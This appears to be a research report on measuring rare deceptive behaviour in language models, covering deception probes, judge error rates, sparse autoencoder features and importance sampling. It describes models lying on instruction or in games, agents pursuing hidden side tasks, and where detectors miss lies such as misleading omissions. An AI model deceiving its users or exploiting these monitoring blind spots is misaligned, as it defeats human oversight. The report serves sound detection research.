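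With the standard instructions, the probe's AUROC on ten sets of deceptive and honest answers ranged from 0.984, in a game where the model had to lie about its identity, to 0.374 on one part of MASK. A figure below 0.5 means honest answers usually scored higher than deceptive ones. The probe flagged one answer in which a model playing a Boeing spokesperson told the truth about the 737 MAX. It also flagged a lot of harmless fiction.

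Choosing the single best probe raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each test set, from a group designed around types of deception such as bluffing and concealment, raised it to 0.797. The 0.797 is somewhat inflated because Natarajan and colleagues chose the probes after seeing the results. They also used artificial examples of 16 types of deception to test whether they could choose a probe in advance. The probe designed for a type was among the best three in 8 of the 16 cases, compared with about 3 expected by chance. Knowing the type of deception in advance therefore helps, but a tester worried about a type that has never occurred won't know it in advance.

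Probes that Natarajan and colleagues trained and tested on the same kind of data had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Scores this high show only that the two classes in a dataset are easy to separate using the activations, and the classes may differ in ways unrelated to honesty.

von Klinski and colleagues tested for such differences. In one test, the model had to give the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choice was between "(13)", which is true but breaks the instruction, and "[11]", which follows it but is false. A probe that has learned to detect disobedience will flag the true answer. They ran three tests like this on eight earlier probes, and every probe failed at least one. Their own probe passed all three, but its training data included answers that conflict with an instruction, so its success on the bracket test is less impressive than it sounds.

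The results in *Telling FIBS* are more encouraging. Its dataset has 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, most of them artificial conversations. Half of the transcripts contain a falsehood that a reader can identify from the transcript alone. Probes trained on this dataset transferred to agents carrying out hidden side tasks, which look quite different. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.980 on BashArena, a set of tasks for agents that operate a computer, compared with 0.976 for the best language model that read only the agents' actions. On SHADE-Arena, performance was still improving at the full training set size. This is good evidence that variety in the training data helps. But the agents were told to do the side tasks, so these too were induced cases.

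That study comes closest to natural deception in a test on politically sensitive questions, which models developed in China often answer falsely. The researchers hadn't trained the models to do this. The probes' AUROC was at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. However, the test used only answers that a judge scored above 90 or below 10 for falsehood, on a scale from 0 to 100. It excluded the evasive answers in between, which are more like the ones that Hollinsworth and colleagues' detector missed.

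### When the judge is wrong

A judge that makes few mistakes can still ruin the estimate for a rare state. Suppose that one input in a million is a true case, and that the judge accepts every true case but also wrongly accepts one harmless input in 10,000. The detector has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. In a sample of 10 million inputs, the counts are:

| | Accepted by the judge | Also flagged by the detector |
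|---|---|---|
| True cases | 10 | 9 |
| Harmless inputs | about 1,000 | about 10 |
| Total | about 1,010 | about 19 |

About 99% of the accepted cases are not deception. The detector appears to catch 19 of the 1,010 accepted cases, or about 2%, although its real recall is 90%.

This calculation assumes that the detector is no more likely to flag the judge's mistakes than any other harmless input. If the detector and the judge both mistake crime fiction for deception, the detector might flag half of the judge's mistakes, and its apparent recall would be about 50%. It would still be about 50% if the detector caught none of the ten true cases, because apparent recall depends almost entirely on how many of the judge's mistakes the detector flags.

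For 90% of the accepted cases to be real, the judge could wrongly accept only about one harmless input in nine million. It is easier to have more careful reviewers check the 1,010 accepted cases. If they wrongly accept one in 100 of the false ones, about 10 false cases remain alongside the 10 true ones. That is much better, but the apparent recall is still near 45%. The reviewers also need to make different mistakes from the judge, or they will remove few of the false cases.

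FIBS estimates that 0.74% of its labels are wrong. That error rate does little harm in its dataset, where half the transcripts contain falsehoods. But if only one input in a million were a true case, a judge that mislabelled harmless inputs at the same rate would produce about 7,400 false cases for every true one.

Judges can also err in the other direction, by not counting subtle omissions as deception. The detector probably misses many of these omissions too, so excluding them from the true cases raises its measured recall.

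Research on human deception also has trouble verifying which statements are lies. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (2026), a meta-analysis of software that judges whether people's words are truthful, found that only 36 reports (12%) used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify. Accuracy tended to be about 6 percentage points higher in studies where researchers couldn't verify the statements at all. For AI models, verification may get harder as the models improve. In a retrospective on a lie-detection contest, EleutherAI notes that most of the lies were factual claims that a judge could check. It is unclear how a judge weaker than the model could assess a lie about how to weigh evidence in new research.

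### Learning from a handful of cases

Careful reviewers may find a few genuine cases of deception, which could then be used to train a probe. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026; a 2025 workshop paper posted in October 2026) tested how well a probe can learn from 1 to 10 positive examples, using spam emails and dishonest answers from MASK. They compared training on equal numbers of positive and harmless examples with training on the same few positive examples and all the available harmless ones (1,750 for spam and 340 for MASK).

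Using all the harmless cases raised the average AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on MASK. Recall at a 1% false-positive rate rose by 9 percentage points on spam and 3 on MASK. The AUROC gain nearly disappeared with 50 or more true cases. Recall fell by 3 points when the email probes were applied to text messages, so the extra harmless cases may partly teach a probe what ordinary email looks like.

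They also had a language model write new spam based on the real examples. Doubling the number of true cases this way raised the AUROC by 0.026 on average, about as much as doubling it with real examples. Multiplying the number by 10 or 20 made the probes worse, probably because they learned the language model's style. Some of the generated examples were also nearly identical.

Language models can easily imitate spam because they have seen so much of it. Tyagi and Heimersheim point out that if only a misaligned model could write new examples of its own misalignment, nobody could easily check whether the examples were accurate or varied. Variations on a false report will probably also be false reports, so they don't help a probe recognise omissions. They are even less useful for measuring recall, because 20 versions of one incident mostly test whether the detector can recognise that incident.

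### Nineteen out of nineteen

A small number of real cases is also weak evidence. If a detector catches all 19 known natural cases, the 95% lower bound on its recall is only 85%, by the reasoning behind the rule of three, because a detector with 85% recall would catch all 19 about one time in 20. One miss would lower the bound to 77%. Raising the bound to 95% would take 59 cases without a miss, and raising it to 99% would take 299.

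The bound of 85% holds only if the 19 cases are independent and representative. Several may come from one model doing similar tasks under similar prompts. If they amount to only ten independent incidents, the bound falls to 74%. Natural cases become known because someone noticed them, so they are probably more blatant than undetected ones. If the detector itself found all 19, it would have caught 19 out of 19 whatever its recall.

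## How learned features behave on rare inputs

A probe learns from labelled examples, and trustworthy examples of deception are scarce. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns features from a model's activations without labels, so it might find a feature for a dangerous state before anyone has a confirmed case of it. The feature would be useful only if it behaved predictably when the state occurred, but nearly everything researchers know about features comes from ordinary text.

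### How a sparse autoencoder learns

An SAE relies on the idea that a model represents a huge number of concepts, of which only a few are relevant to any one token. Training works as follows:

1. Run the model on a large amount of text and record the activations h at one layer.
2. For each h, compute the strength of every feature, fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · h + bᵢ), where eᵢ is a direction and bᵢ an offset. The ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the feature fires only if its score is positive.
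3. Rebuild the activations from the features that fired: ĥ = b₀ + Σ fᵢdᵢ, where dᵢ is the feature's output direction.
4. Adjust all the directions and offsets to reduce |h − ĥ|² + λ Σ fᵢ|dᵢ|.

The first term in step 4 penalises reconstruction error. The second penalises total feature strength, which pushes the SAE to represent each token with few features. The coefficient λ sets the balance between the two terms.

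Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features fired on each token. Some responded to concrete things, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and others to errors in code, flattery or deception. Templeton and colleagues warned against drawing strong conclusions from the deception features, because they may fire when the model is only processing text about lying.

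"Scaling Monosemanticity" called a feature "dead" if it didn't fire in a sample of 10 million tokens, and 65% of the features in its largest sparse autoencoder were dead. A feature that fired every time a once-in-a-billion-tokens event occurred, and at no other time, would have a 99% chance of counting as dead.

### Four measurements

Let A be the target event and f the feature's strength. A tester would want to know four things about the feature when A occurs:

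- How often it fires, P(f > c | A), for some threshold c. Interpretability researchers call this sensitivity. It is the feature's recall if the feature serves as a detector.
- How strongly it fires. A feature that usually reaches 8 on ordinary examples but only 1 during the event still fires, but would not trigger an alarm set at 5.
- Whether it keeps its ordinary meaning, or fires during the event for some unrelated reason.
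- What changes in the output when the tester removes it.

A feature's specificity is the share of its firings that match its description. (This is the feature's precision if it serves as a detector. In medicine, specificity means the share of people without a condition who test negative.) A feature can have high specificity but very low sensitivity. Suppose a billion inputs include 1,000 cases of deception, and a feature fires on 200 inputs, 190 of them deceptive. Its specificity is 95%, but it misses 810 of the 1,000 cases, so its sensitivity is only 19%. Studying all 200 firings would not reveal the missed cases.

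### What top examples leave out

Researchers usually interpret a feature by reading its top examples, the texts in a large sample that activate it most strongly. If an event occurs once in a billion tokens, a sample of 100 million tokens has only about a 10% chance of containing it. Even if the sample contains the event, it will be among the top 20 examples only if it activates the feature more strongly than nearly all the ordinary text. Many samples are smaller. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) used 10 million tokens, and 15% of the features in a 131,000-feature SAE never fired on them.

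Top examples misled researchers even before SAEs became popular. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied single neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google. Among questions from the website Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with a date and described a historical event, and in novels they described people taking things out of pockets and bags. Neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four collections of text.

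Bolukbasi and colleagues also tested random directions in activation space. Annotators agreed that the top sentences shared a pattern for 82% of the random directions and 80% of the neurons, but for only 14% of random sets of sentences. A clear pattern is therefore weak evidence that a direction has a meaning of its own. They attribute the patterns to each text collection occupying its own region of activation space, where similar sentences lie close together. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be similar.

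SAE features are generally easier to interpret than neurons, as Templeton and colleagues found when they compared random samples of both. But *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) notes that the choice of text determines which features researchers can score at all. A rare event could also change what a feature appears to mean, as happened across the four collections of text in the BERT study.

Descriptions are also least reliable when a feature fires weakly. For each of four features with simple meanings, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate how well about 1,000 activating texts fitted the feature's description. The texts with the strongest activations all fitted well, but those with weaker activations were often only loosely related. A forum post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, objects to the name "Golden Gate Bridge feature" because the bridge is irrelevant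 most of the time the feature fires. If a rare state activates a deception feature weakly, the feature's name may describe little of what is happening.

### How often features miss

Templeton and colleagues (2024) found feature sensitivity hard to measure rigorously. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) devised a way to measure it for thousands of features. For each feature, they collected 15 texts that activated it, had a language model write 10 similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts activated the feature.

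In an SAE with a million features, 1,347 of the features tested had clear interpretations. Of these, 82 (6%) fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. Most interpretable features therefore did well, although each was tested on only ten texts. The misses were probably genuine, because human judges rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, and gave the same rating to 83% of actual examples. Average sensitivity, the share of new texts on which a feature fired, was lower in larger SAEs, at 0.85 to 0.87 with a million features compared with 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000.

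Feature absorption is one known reason a learned feature can fail to fire on inputs it seems to cover. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) incurs a lower sparsity penalty if a general feature, such as "maths", doesn't fire when a narrower one, such as "algebra", does. A general deception feature could likewise fail to fire on a particular kind of lie if the SAE has learned a narrower feature for it.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested whether features still activate when the text is paraphrased. They used TopK SAEs, which keep only the k highest-scoring features for each token. As they made the SAEs larger and raised k, the sensitivity of rarer features fell from 0.650 to 0.585, while that of common features fell from 0.998 to 0.956. When they varied the two settings separately, raising k from 32 to 128 lowered the rarer features' sensitivity by 14.8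 percentage points, but changing the number of features made almost no difference.

Rarer features often score barely high enough to make the top k, so a small change in wording can push them out. Those nearest the cutoff disappeared after 94.1% of paraphrases, compared with 0.6% for those furthest from it. Extra training to keep features scoring above competing features raised the sensitivity of the rarer ones by 8.8 points.

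The two studies differ on the cause. Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity fell as the number of features grew and rose when more of them could fire at once. The difference may come from the types of SAE, the size range or the focus on rarer features.

Neither study included features as rare as the ones this report is concerned with. The features Huang and colleagues call rare fire on 0.5% to 5% of tokens. Tian and colleagues excluded features with fewer than 15 examples in 2 million tokens, so a feature that fires once in a billion tokens would need about 15 billion tokens to qualify. Both studies also started from texts that already activated the feature. A deception feature that fires on false statements but never on misleading omissions could therefore score 100%, because every new text would be another false statement.

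### Sparse features and plain probes

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoder (SAE) features make better detectors than ordinary probes. They trained classifiers for 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as identifying front-page headlines, under conditions that included few examples, unbalanced classes and wrong labels. Adding SAE-based probes to a set of standard methods did not improve average performance in any of these conditions.

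An earlier Anthropic report found a slight advantage for SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar advantage when SAE probes could use every token in the text but ordinary probes could use only the last one. In that setup, the SAE probes outperformed ordinary probes on 19.6% of datasets. That fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could use every token too.

A feature that is a reliable detector on familiar inputs can fail on unfamiliar ones. One learned feature identified English sentences containing the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99. On French translations of those sentences, its AUROC dropped to 0.64 because the feature doesn't fire on the French phrase. This failure wasn't apparent from the feature's top examples.

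The most unbalanced of these datasets had 5% positive cases, so the study doesn't show how either method handles one positive case in a million. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared the two methods on deception, using Gemma-2-27B. SAE features did about as well as the original activations or slightly worse, except on some tests where the model was under pressure to do harm.

*Position* (2025) argues that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts. This would help with states nobody has thought to build a probe for, as long as the SAE learns features for them.

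### Rare concepts may have no feature

An SAE has a limited number of features. Using one to represent a concept reduces the error a little each time the concept appears, so the total benefit is proportional to the concept's frequency. Training therefore tends to produce features for common concepts over rare ones.

Templeton and colleagues measured how common a concept must be for a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to learn a feature for it, using the names of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. In each SAE, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. The largest SAE had about 12 million live features, so a concept reached that 50% chance at slightly below one mention in 12 million tokens. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need an SAE with about a billion live features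 to have the same chance. If 65% of features were dead, as in their largest SAE, the total would be nearly three billion.

They suggest that the pattern may reflect Zipf's law, under which the nth most common item in a collection has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/n. If an SAE learned the N most common concepts, the rarest of them would then have a frequency of around 1/N.

Vision models may have a similar problem. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) looked for a feature that detects birds with purple underparts, which appeared in very few of the training photographs. None of the four images retrieved for the best-matching feature had the colour.

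A model can have a concept for which the SAE has no feature. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the largest SAE had features for only about 60% of them. The model can also represent a rare concept by combining common ones, much as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. A plan to deceive an auditor might have no feature of its own and appear instead as a deception feature and an auditing feature firing together. The frequencies in this study are for words in text, and nobody knows whether the rule holds for states the model enters while it acts.

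A tester could train an SAE on text in which the rare state is more common, but would first have to find or produce enough of that text.

### Sampling inputs that activate a feature

Importance sampling can be used to study a feature's strongest responses without waiting for them to occur by chance. Inputs are drawn in proportion to p(x) exp(f(x)/T), where p(x) is the input's probability under the reference distribution, f(x) is the feature's activation, and T controls how strongly the sampling favors high activations. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) used this formula in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* to generate images that show what features in a vision model respond to. The procedure proposed below has not been tested. It applies the formula to text by extending Wu and Hilton's MHIS from an output logit to a feature, and uses weights to recover probabilities.

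1. Choose a reference distribution with a computable p(x). Let f(x) be the feature's highest score anywhere in the text, *before* the ReLU. After the ReLU, most texts would score exactly zero and the gradient would give no guidance.
2. Run random walks as MHIS does, but use the gradient of f to propose each new token. Call the current text x and the proposed one x′.
3. Accept x′ with probability r, or always if r is above 1, where r = [p(x′)/p(x)] × exp((f(x′) − f(x))/T) × [φ(x|x′)/φ(x′|x)]. Here φ(x′|x) is the chance of proposing x′ from x. The last factor corrects for proposing some changes more often than their reverse.
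4. Discard the early steps, as in MHIS.
5. Give each remaining text a weight of exp(−f(x)/T). The estimated probability that the feature scores above c is the weight of the texts above c, divided by the total weight.
6. Have a judge label the texts above c. The weighted share that fits the feature's description estimates its specificity at that strength.

Wu and Hilton chose T by trying nine values on tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³. A tester could similarly tune T on thresholds that the feature crosses often enough to check by naive sampling.

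Step 5 can produce a large error if the pull is strong. Suppose the scores of ordinary texts follow a standard Gaussian, so about one text in 3.5 million scores above the threshold of 5. With T = 0.2, the average score rises to 5 and half the draws exceed the threshold. But most of the total weight should come from texts that score around zero, and 1,000 draws will probably include none below 1. The total is then too small, which typically makes the estimate more than ten times too high.

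The solution is to increase the pull gradually, as *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* does, so that each set of draws overlaps with the next. In this example, six sets of 1,000 independent draws would give a relative error of about 12%, while naive sampling would need about 240 million draws for the same precision. Draws from a random walk are not independent, so the real saving would be smaller. (Wu and Hilton found that this part of the calculation contributed little to their errors.)

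Activation maximisation searches for an input that activates a feature as strongly as possible. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) tests a model that writes such texts on request. The best of eight attempts activated 89% of 512 SAE features, and for 31% of them it produced a stronger activation than any text in a sample of 10 million tokens. This method is an efficient way to find out what a feature can respond to, but it doesn't estimate how likely those inputs are. A text that activates a feature more strongly than anything in the sample could be similar to what users write every day, or it might never occur in use.

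Zhou and colleagues add that maximisation can produce unnatural inputs, and that collecting real examples above a threshold mostly yields examples just above it. Sampling with a moderate T is a compromise, since p(x) gives more weight to natural inputs and the exponential gives more weight to inputs that strongly activate the feature. As T approaches zero, sampling becomes activation maximisation.

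### Choosing by feature or by event

Sampling guided by a feature can't measure what the feature misses. In the Gaussian example, the proposal distribution makes a text with a score of zero about 270,000 times rarer than it is under the reference distribution. If the feature scores zero on misleading omissions, they will be even harder to find than with naive sampling. Measuring the feature's sensitivity requires cases chosen because the event occurred, regardless of the feature's score.

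| Question | Cases chosen because the feature fires | Cases chosen because the event occurred |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the feature fire overall? | Yes, after weighting | No |
| What does it respond to? | Yes | Only during the event |
| How many true cases does it miss? | No | Yes |
| How strongly does it fire during the event? | Only for the cases it catches | Yes |

In the earlier example, feature-guided sampling could establish that the feature fires on 200 inputs in a billion and that 95% of these are deceptive. It would give the same answer whether the billion inputs contained 190 cases of deception or 100,000. Combining the two kinds of sample gives the rate of the event itself:

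P(event) = P(fires) × P(event | fires) / P(fires | event)

where the last term is the sensitivity. With a sensitivity of 19%, this comes to 2 × 10⁻⁷ × 0.95/0.19, or one in a million. If the 19% came from 100 cases, its 95% interval would run from about 12% to 28%, and the event's rate could be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.5 in a million. The 100 cases would also have to be representative of deception under the reference distribution.

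*The Secret Agenda* (2025) studied cases in which models lied. It used a game that gives models a reason to lie about their faction, and all 38 models tested did so. In the Gemma and Llama models with available SAEs, features that automated labelling had linked to deception seldom fired during the lies. By contrast, *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) found features that were almost always on under one kind of instruction, truthful or deceptive, and off under the other. It selected those features because they differed most between the two, and the model was lying on instruction, so they may track the instruction more than the lie.

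The game doesn't show that SAEs lack information about strategic lies, because the feature labels could be wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified Italian topics almost perfectly but had the automated label "names of researchers and scientific authors". *The Secret Agenda* reports that in a separate insider-trading test, unlabelled features, taken together, distinguished groups of deceptive responses from groups of honest ones.

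### Removing a feature

Even a feature that fires during every lie may have no influence on what the model says. To check, a tester can ablate the feature, which means subtracting its contribution, fᵢdᵢ, from the activations and letting the later layers run as usual. The tester then measures the change in some output, such as how much more likely the model is to give the false answer than the true one.

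Templeton and colleagues measured how much individual features contributed to a model's answer on a prompt in which John says he wants to be alone and the model has to say how he feels. The two features that contributed most to the answer "sad" were one that responds to a desire to be alone and one that responds to sadness. Some of the most active features were less informative, including one that responds to the word "be" in phrases like "want to be", so how strongly a feature activates is an unreliable guide to how much it affects the answer.

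They also ran a different test, fixing features at extreme values. Setting the code-error feature to three times its usual maximum made the model report an error in correct code. This shows that the feature *can* affect the output, but it may play no part in a particular rare failure. If a feature is inactive during a lie, ablating it changes nothing, even if forcing it to a high value would change the answer. In *The Secret Agenda*, turning deception features up or down didn't stop the lies.

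The measured effect of ablation also depends on which cases are tested. Suppose researchers ablate the feature with 19% sensitivity only in cases of deception where it fires, and the model then tells the truth in half of them. Across all cases of deception, ablation would prevent fewer than one lie in ten.

If ablating a feature has no effect, the feature may still have been involved, because other features can carry the same information. A tester can check for this by removing several related features at once. But the SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained left up to 35% of the variation in the activations unexplained, and a lie that depends on the unexplained part would still occur after every feature was removed.

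## Checking an estimate that cannot be verified by brute force

Confirming an estimated probability of one in a billion to within 10% by counting would take about 100 billion samples. A tester who can't run that many has to use indirect checks, and an estimate can pass all of them and still be wrong by orders of magnitude.

### Events with known probabilities

The simplest check is to try the method on similar events that are common enough to count. For a probe, this could mean lowering the threshold until one input in 1,000 or one in 10,000 exceeds it. This catches bugs and badly chosen settings, but accuracy on these events may not carry over to rarer ones, and the best method may change. In Parulekar and Liu's tests on a two-layer model, QLD (which recombines parts of ordinary activations) had an average loss six times lower than GA-AMLS (which uses splitting in activation space) for tokens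 with probabilities above about 5 in 10 million. For tokens with probabilities between about one and five in a billion, QLD's loss was about six times higher than GA-AMLS's.

A tester can also plant an event with a known frequency. For example, they could train a copy of the model to misbehave whenever three positions in the prompt contain particular words, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing there. If the words are independent and the training works reliably, the event's probability is one in a billion. The tester can then check whether the method recovers that figure without access to the trigger. The token events that Yang and colleagues used serve the same purpose without retraining, because the model's token probabilities show how rare each event is.

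Planted events may be easier to find than real ones. Yang and colleagues trained each proposal using the target token's own log-probability, and nobody is likely to have such a good search signal for deception. In a preliminary experiment, they took a proposal trained for one token and changed the event to require more tokens or to accept alternatives. The error grew as the event moved further from the one the proposal was trained for.

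Planted cases can also be used to check a recall estimate. Suppose a tester adds 1,000 transcripts of staged deception to real traffic, and the detector flags 600 of them. If genuine cases are much rarer than staged ones, the tester's sampling and labelling procedure should estimate recall at about 60%. This tests the procedure but provides little evidence about the detector's recall on genuine cases.

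### Why stable results can be wrong

Similar answers from repeated runs are weak evidence that an estimate is accurate. When Parulekar and Liu ran GA-AMLS five times on each of 264 tokens, differences between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the variance in its errors, measured on a log scale, for any combination of model and prompt type.

The sampler's internal diagnostics didn't reveal the problem either. It accepted close to the intended 57% of moves even in runs that produced severe underestimates. In the runs examined, a particle's score was only weakly correlated with its earlier value after tens of moves, out of 900 at each stage. The sampler was probably exploring the fitted distribution well, but that distribution had the wrong tail.

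Effective sample size has a similar weakness, because a case the sampler never draws can't affect it. Xu (2026), in *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*, proves that if a sampler reproduces one part of a distribution exactly and never draws from the rest, all its weights are equal, so its effective sample size equals the number of draws however much it misses. In one test, the sampler covered only one of the distribution's eight separate clusters. It missed 87% of the distribution, but its effective sample size was about 99% of the number of draws.

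The usual formula for effective sample size can give too high a value even when the proposal covers all of the target. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018) compared the formula with the true value when the target and proposal were normal distributions with different means. The formula overestimated the true value in every case, and the error grew as the means moved further apart.

When an estimate uses several proposals, they can also duplicate one another. Five steered models, for example, might all produce the same kind of lie with well-balanced weights. *Beyond Effective Sample Size* (2026) proposes a measure of how many proposals contribute something distinct, which would reveal this duplication. But this measure is also based on the drawn cases, so it can't detect a kind of lie that none of the models produces.

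Waiting until the estimated variance is small doesn't ensure that there are enough samples. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that this test will probably pass at or before a sample size that depends only on the chosen tolerance, not on the problem's difficulty. The number of draws needed is roughly e^D, where D is the average of log(R\*/Q) over true cases, R\* is the ideal proposal and Q is the actual one.

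In the earlier two-route example, an agent misleads its user by false statements (10% of true cases) or by omissions (90%), and the proposal draws these with probabilities 0.5 and 0.00001. This gives

D = 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.00001) ≈ 10.1

and e^D is about 24,500 draws. Even that is optimistic here, because the first omission takes 100,000 draws on average. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) restates a bound from the same work which implies that, with far too few draws, the estimate will usually be too low. Unfortunately, a tester can't calculate D without already knowing how the event happens.

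### Searching for missed routes

A better test of coverage is to find true cases by some other means and calculate their importance weights. In the two-route example, every false statement in the sample has a weight of 2 × 10⁻⁷. If a red team finds one misleading omission, running both models over its text gives a weight of 0.09, which is 450,000 times higher. This one case shows that the proposal samples omissions far too rarely.

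Xu makes a similar argument for samplers in general. Detecting a region the sampler misses requires only one point inside it and a rough estimate of its size, whereas fixing the problem requires retraining the sampler. Xu's check searches for regions from many random starting points and compares their estimated sizes with how often the sampler visits them. On test distributions with known answers, it estimated the missing share to within 0.001, using 2.7% of the computation needed to train the sampler.

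The search can miss regions too. In one run, 8 starting points led to four of the eight clusters, and increasing the number to 32 found no others. The search therefore looked complete, but its estimate of the missing share was off by 0.29. Xu also proves that no finite number of queries can rule out a large region that they all missed.

Another check requires no extra sampling: the importance weights of all draws, including those where the event doesn't occur, should average 1. If a sampler can reach only 13% of the reference distribution, the weights will average about 0.13. This check can reveal large gaps in coverage, but not a missing rare event. A proposal that never produced omissions would miss only nine ten-millionths of the reference distribution, so the average would fall from 1 to 0.9999991.

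### Agreement between methods

Two methods that rely on different assumptions are less likely to make the same mistake. Importance sampling tends to underestimate when it misses a route, while Parulekar and Liu found that QLD tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Agreement between the two is better evidence than two runs of either one. A large disagreement shows that at least one is wrong.

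QLD sometimes gives severe underestimates as well, so the two estimates can't be treated as lower and upper limits. Methods can also miss the same things. QLD and GA-AMLS both depend on activations from ordinary prompts, so neither would detect a mechanism that those prompts never activate. Similarly, a steered proposal and a retrained one may both miss omissions if their designers considered only false statements.

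### Scoring an estimate

Comparing methods on events with known probabilities requires a way to score each method's errors. Ordinary squared error is unsuitable because it mostly ignores the rarest events. Estimating one in a million for an event with a probability of one in a billion is 1,000 times too high, yet it has about the same squared error as being 10% too high for an event with a probability of one in 100,000.

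Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio of the true probability p to the estimate p̂:

loss = p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1

A correct estimate has a penalty of zero. An estimate ten times too low has a penalty of 10 − 2.3 − 1, or about 6.7, and one ten times too high has a penalty of 0.1 + 2.3 − 1, or about 1.4. An estimate of zero has an infinite penalty.

This loss is also a proper scoring rule, so someone who is unsure of p minimises their expected loss by reporting the mean of their beliefs about p. If they think p is equally likely to be 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁸, the best answer is about 5 × 10⁻⁵. Under squared error on a log scale, the best answer would be 10⁻⁶, which is 50 times lower.

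Wu and Hilton replaced each estimate x with axᶜ + b to get rid of zeros. They fitted a, b and c separately for each method and input distribution to minimise the loss.

Parulekar and Liu object that this requires the true probabilities, which a tester wouldn't have. The fit can also hide a consistent bias. If a method's estimates were exactly 100 times too low, setting a to 100 would make the method look perfect.

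### How much worse is an underestimate?

Parulekar and Liu's alternative, the Shifted-Power Bregman (SPB) loss, scores raw estimates, including zeros:

loss = p^(α−2) × ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = p to t = p̂

The integral adds up a penalty over every value t between the truth and the estimate. Raising α increases the penalty at small t, so underestimates are penalized more relative to overestimates. The factor in front keeps the penalty for a tenfold error about the same however rare the event is, and the small constant ε keeps the penalty finite at zero. When α is 2 and ε is 0, this is the Itakura–Saito loss. The table gives the penalty for various errors when ε is negligible.

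| Estimate | α = 1.5 | α = 2 | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times too low | 16.2 | 94.4 | 4,900 |
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 | 40.5 |
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 100 times too high | 16.2 | 3.6 | 0.5 |

The choice of α determines whether GA-AMLS or QLD comes out ahead. These are their average losses over the eight input distributions, with lower numbers better within each value of α:

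| Model | QLD, α = 1.5 | GA-AMLS, α = 1.5 | QLD, α = 2 | GA-AMLS, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 67.3 | 17.3 | 7.9 | 670 |
| 2 layers | 53.7 | 50.8 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 4 layers | 47.0 | 27.6 | 857 | 4,547 |

GA-AMLS is usually closer to the truth than QLD, but its occasional severe underestimates incur very large penalties when α is 2. Prompts made of hexadecimal strings account for about 93% of its average penalty on the two-layer model. QLD benefits from its tendency to overestimate.

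Calibration affects the rankings too. With Wu and Hilton's fitted curves and the Itakura–Saito loss, at least one importance-sampling method beat QLD in 23 of the 24 combinations of model and input distribution. When Parulekar and Liu scored the raw estimates with α at 2, which gives almost the same loss, QLD beat both importance-sampling methods in all 24. They also fixed a bug in the public QLD code that had made its estimates worse, which may explain part of the change.

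For an audit of catastrophic risks, Parulekar and Liu suggest setting α between 3 and 6. A high α makes sense if missing a catastrophe is far worse than a false alarm, but it makes useless estimates look good. With α at 3, the penalty for an overestimate is never more than 0.5, the same as the penalty for an estimate of half the true value. A method that answered "100%" for every event would therefore beat one whose estimates were always three times too low. I would be wary of any ranking that uses such a high α without showing how large the overestimates were.

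### When an average hides large errors

Yang and colleagues had a different problem with averages. A common measure of accuracy is the relative squared error, (p̂/p − 1)², averaged over repeated runs. This error is at most 1 for an underestimate but 9,801 for an estimate 100 times too high. A few extreme overestimates can therefore dominate the true average even if they are too rare to appear in the runs someone actually does.

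In the two-route example with 1,000 draws per run, about 99% of runs give an estimate that is a tenth of the true value, for a squared relative error of 0.81. The other 1% give an estimate about 90 times the true value, for a squared relative error of nearly 8,000. The true average of this error is about 81, but a tester who does 50 runs has a 60% chance of seeing only the low estimates and measuring 0.81.

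The measure also favors methods that miss the event. A method that always estimates zero has a relative squared error of exactly 1. For an event with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, naive sampling with 128 draws has a relative squared error of about 78 million, so always estimating zero would look like a huge improvement. Yang and colleagues saw a milder version of this in their results, where the token with the worst estimates, which were widely scattered and mostly too low, showed the largest improvement over naive sampling.

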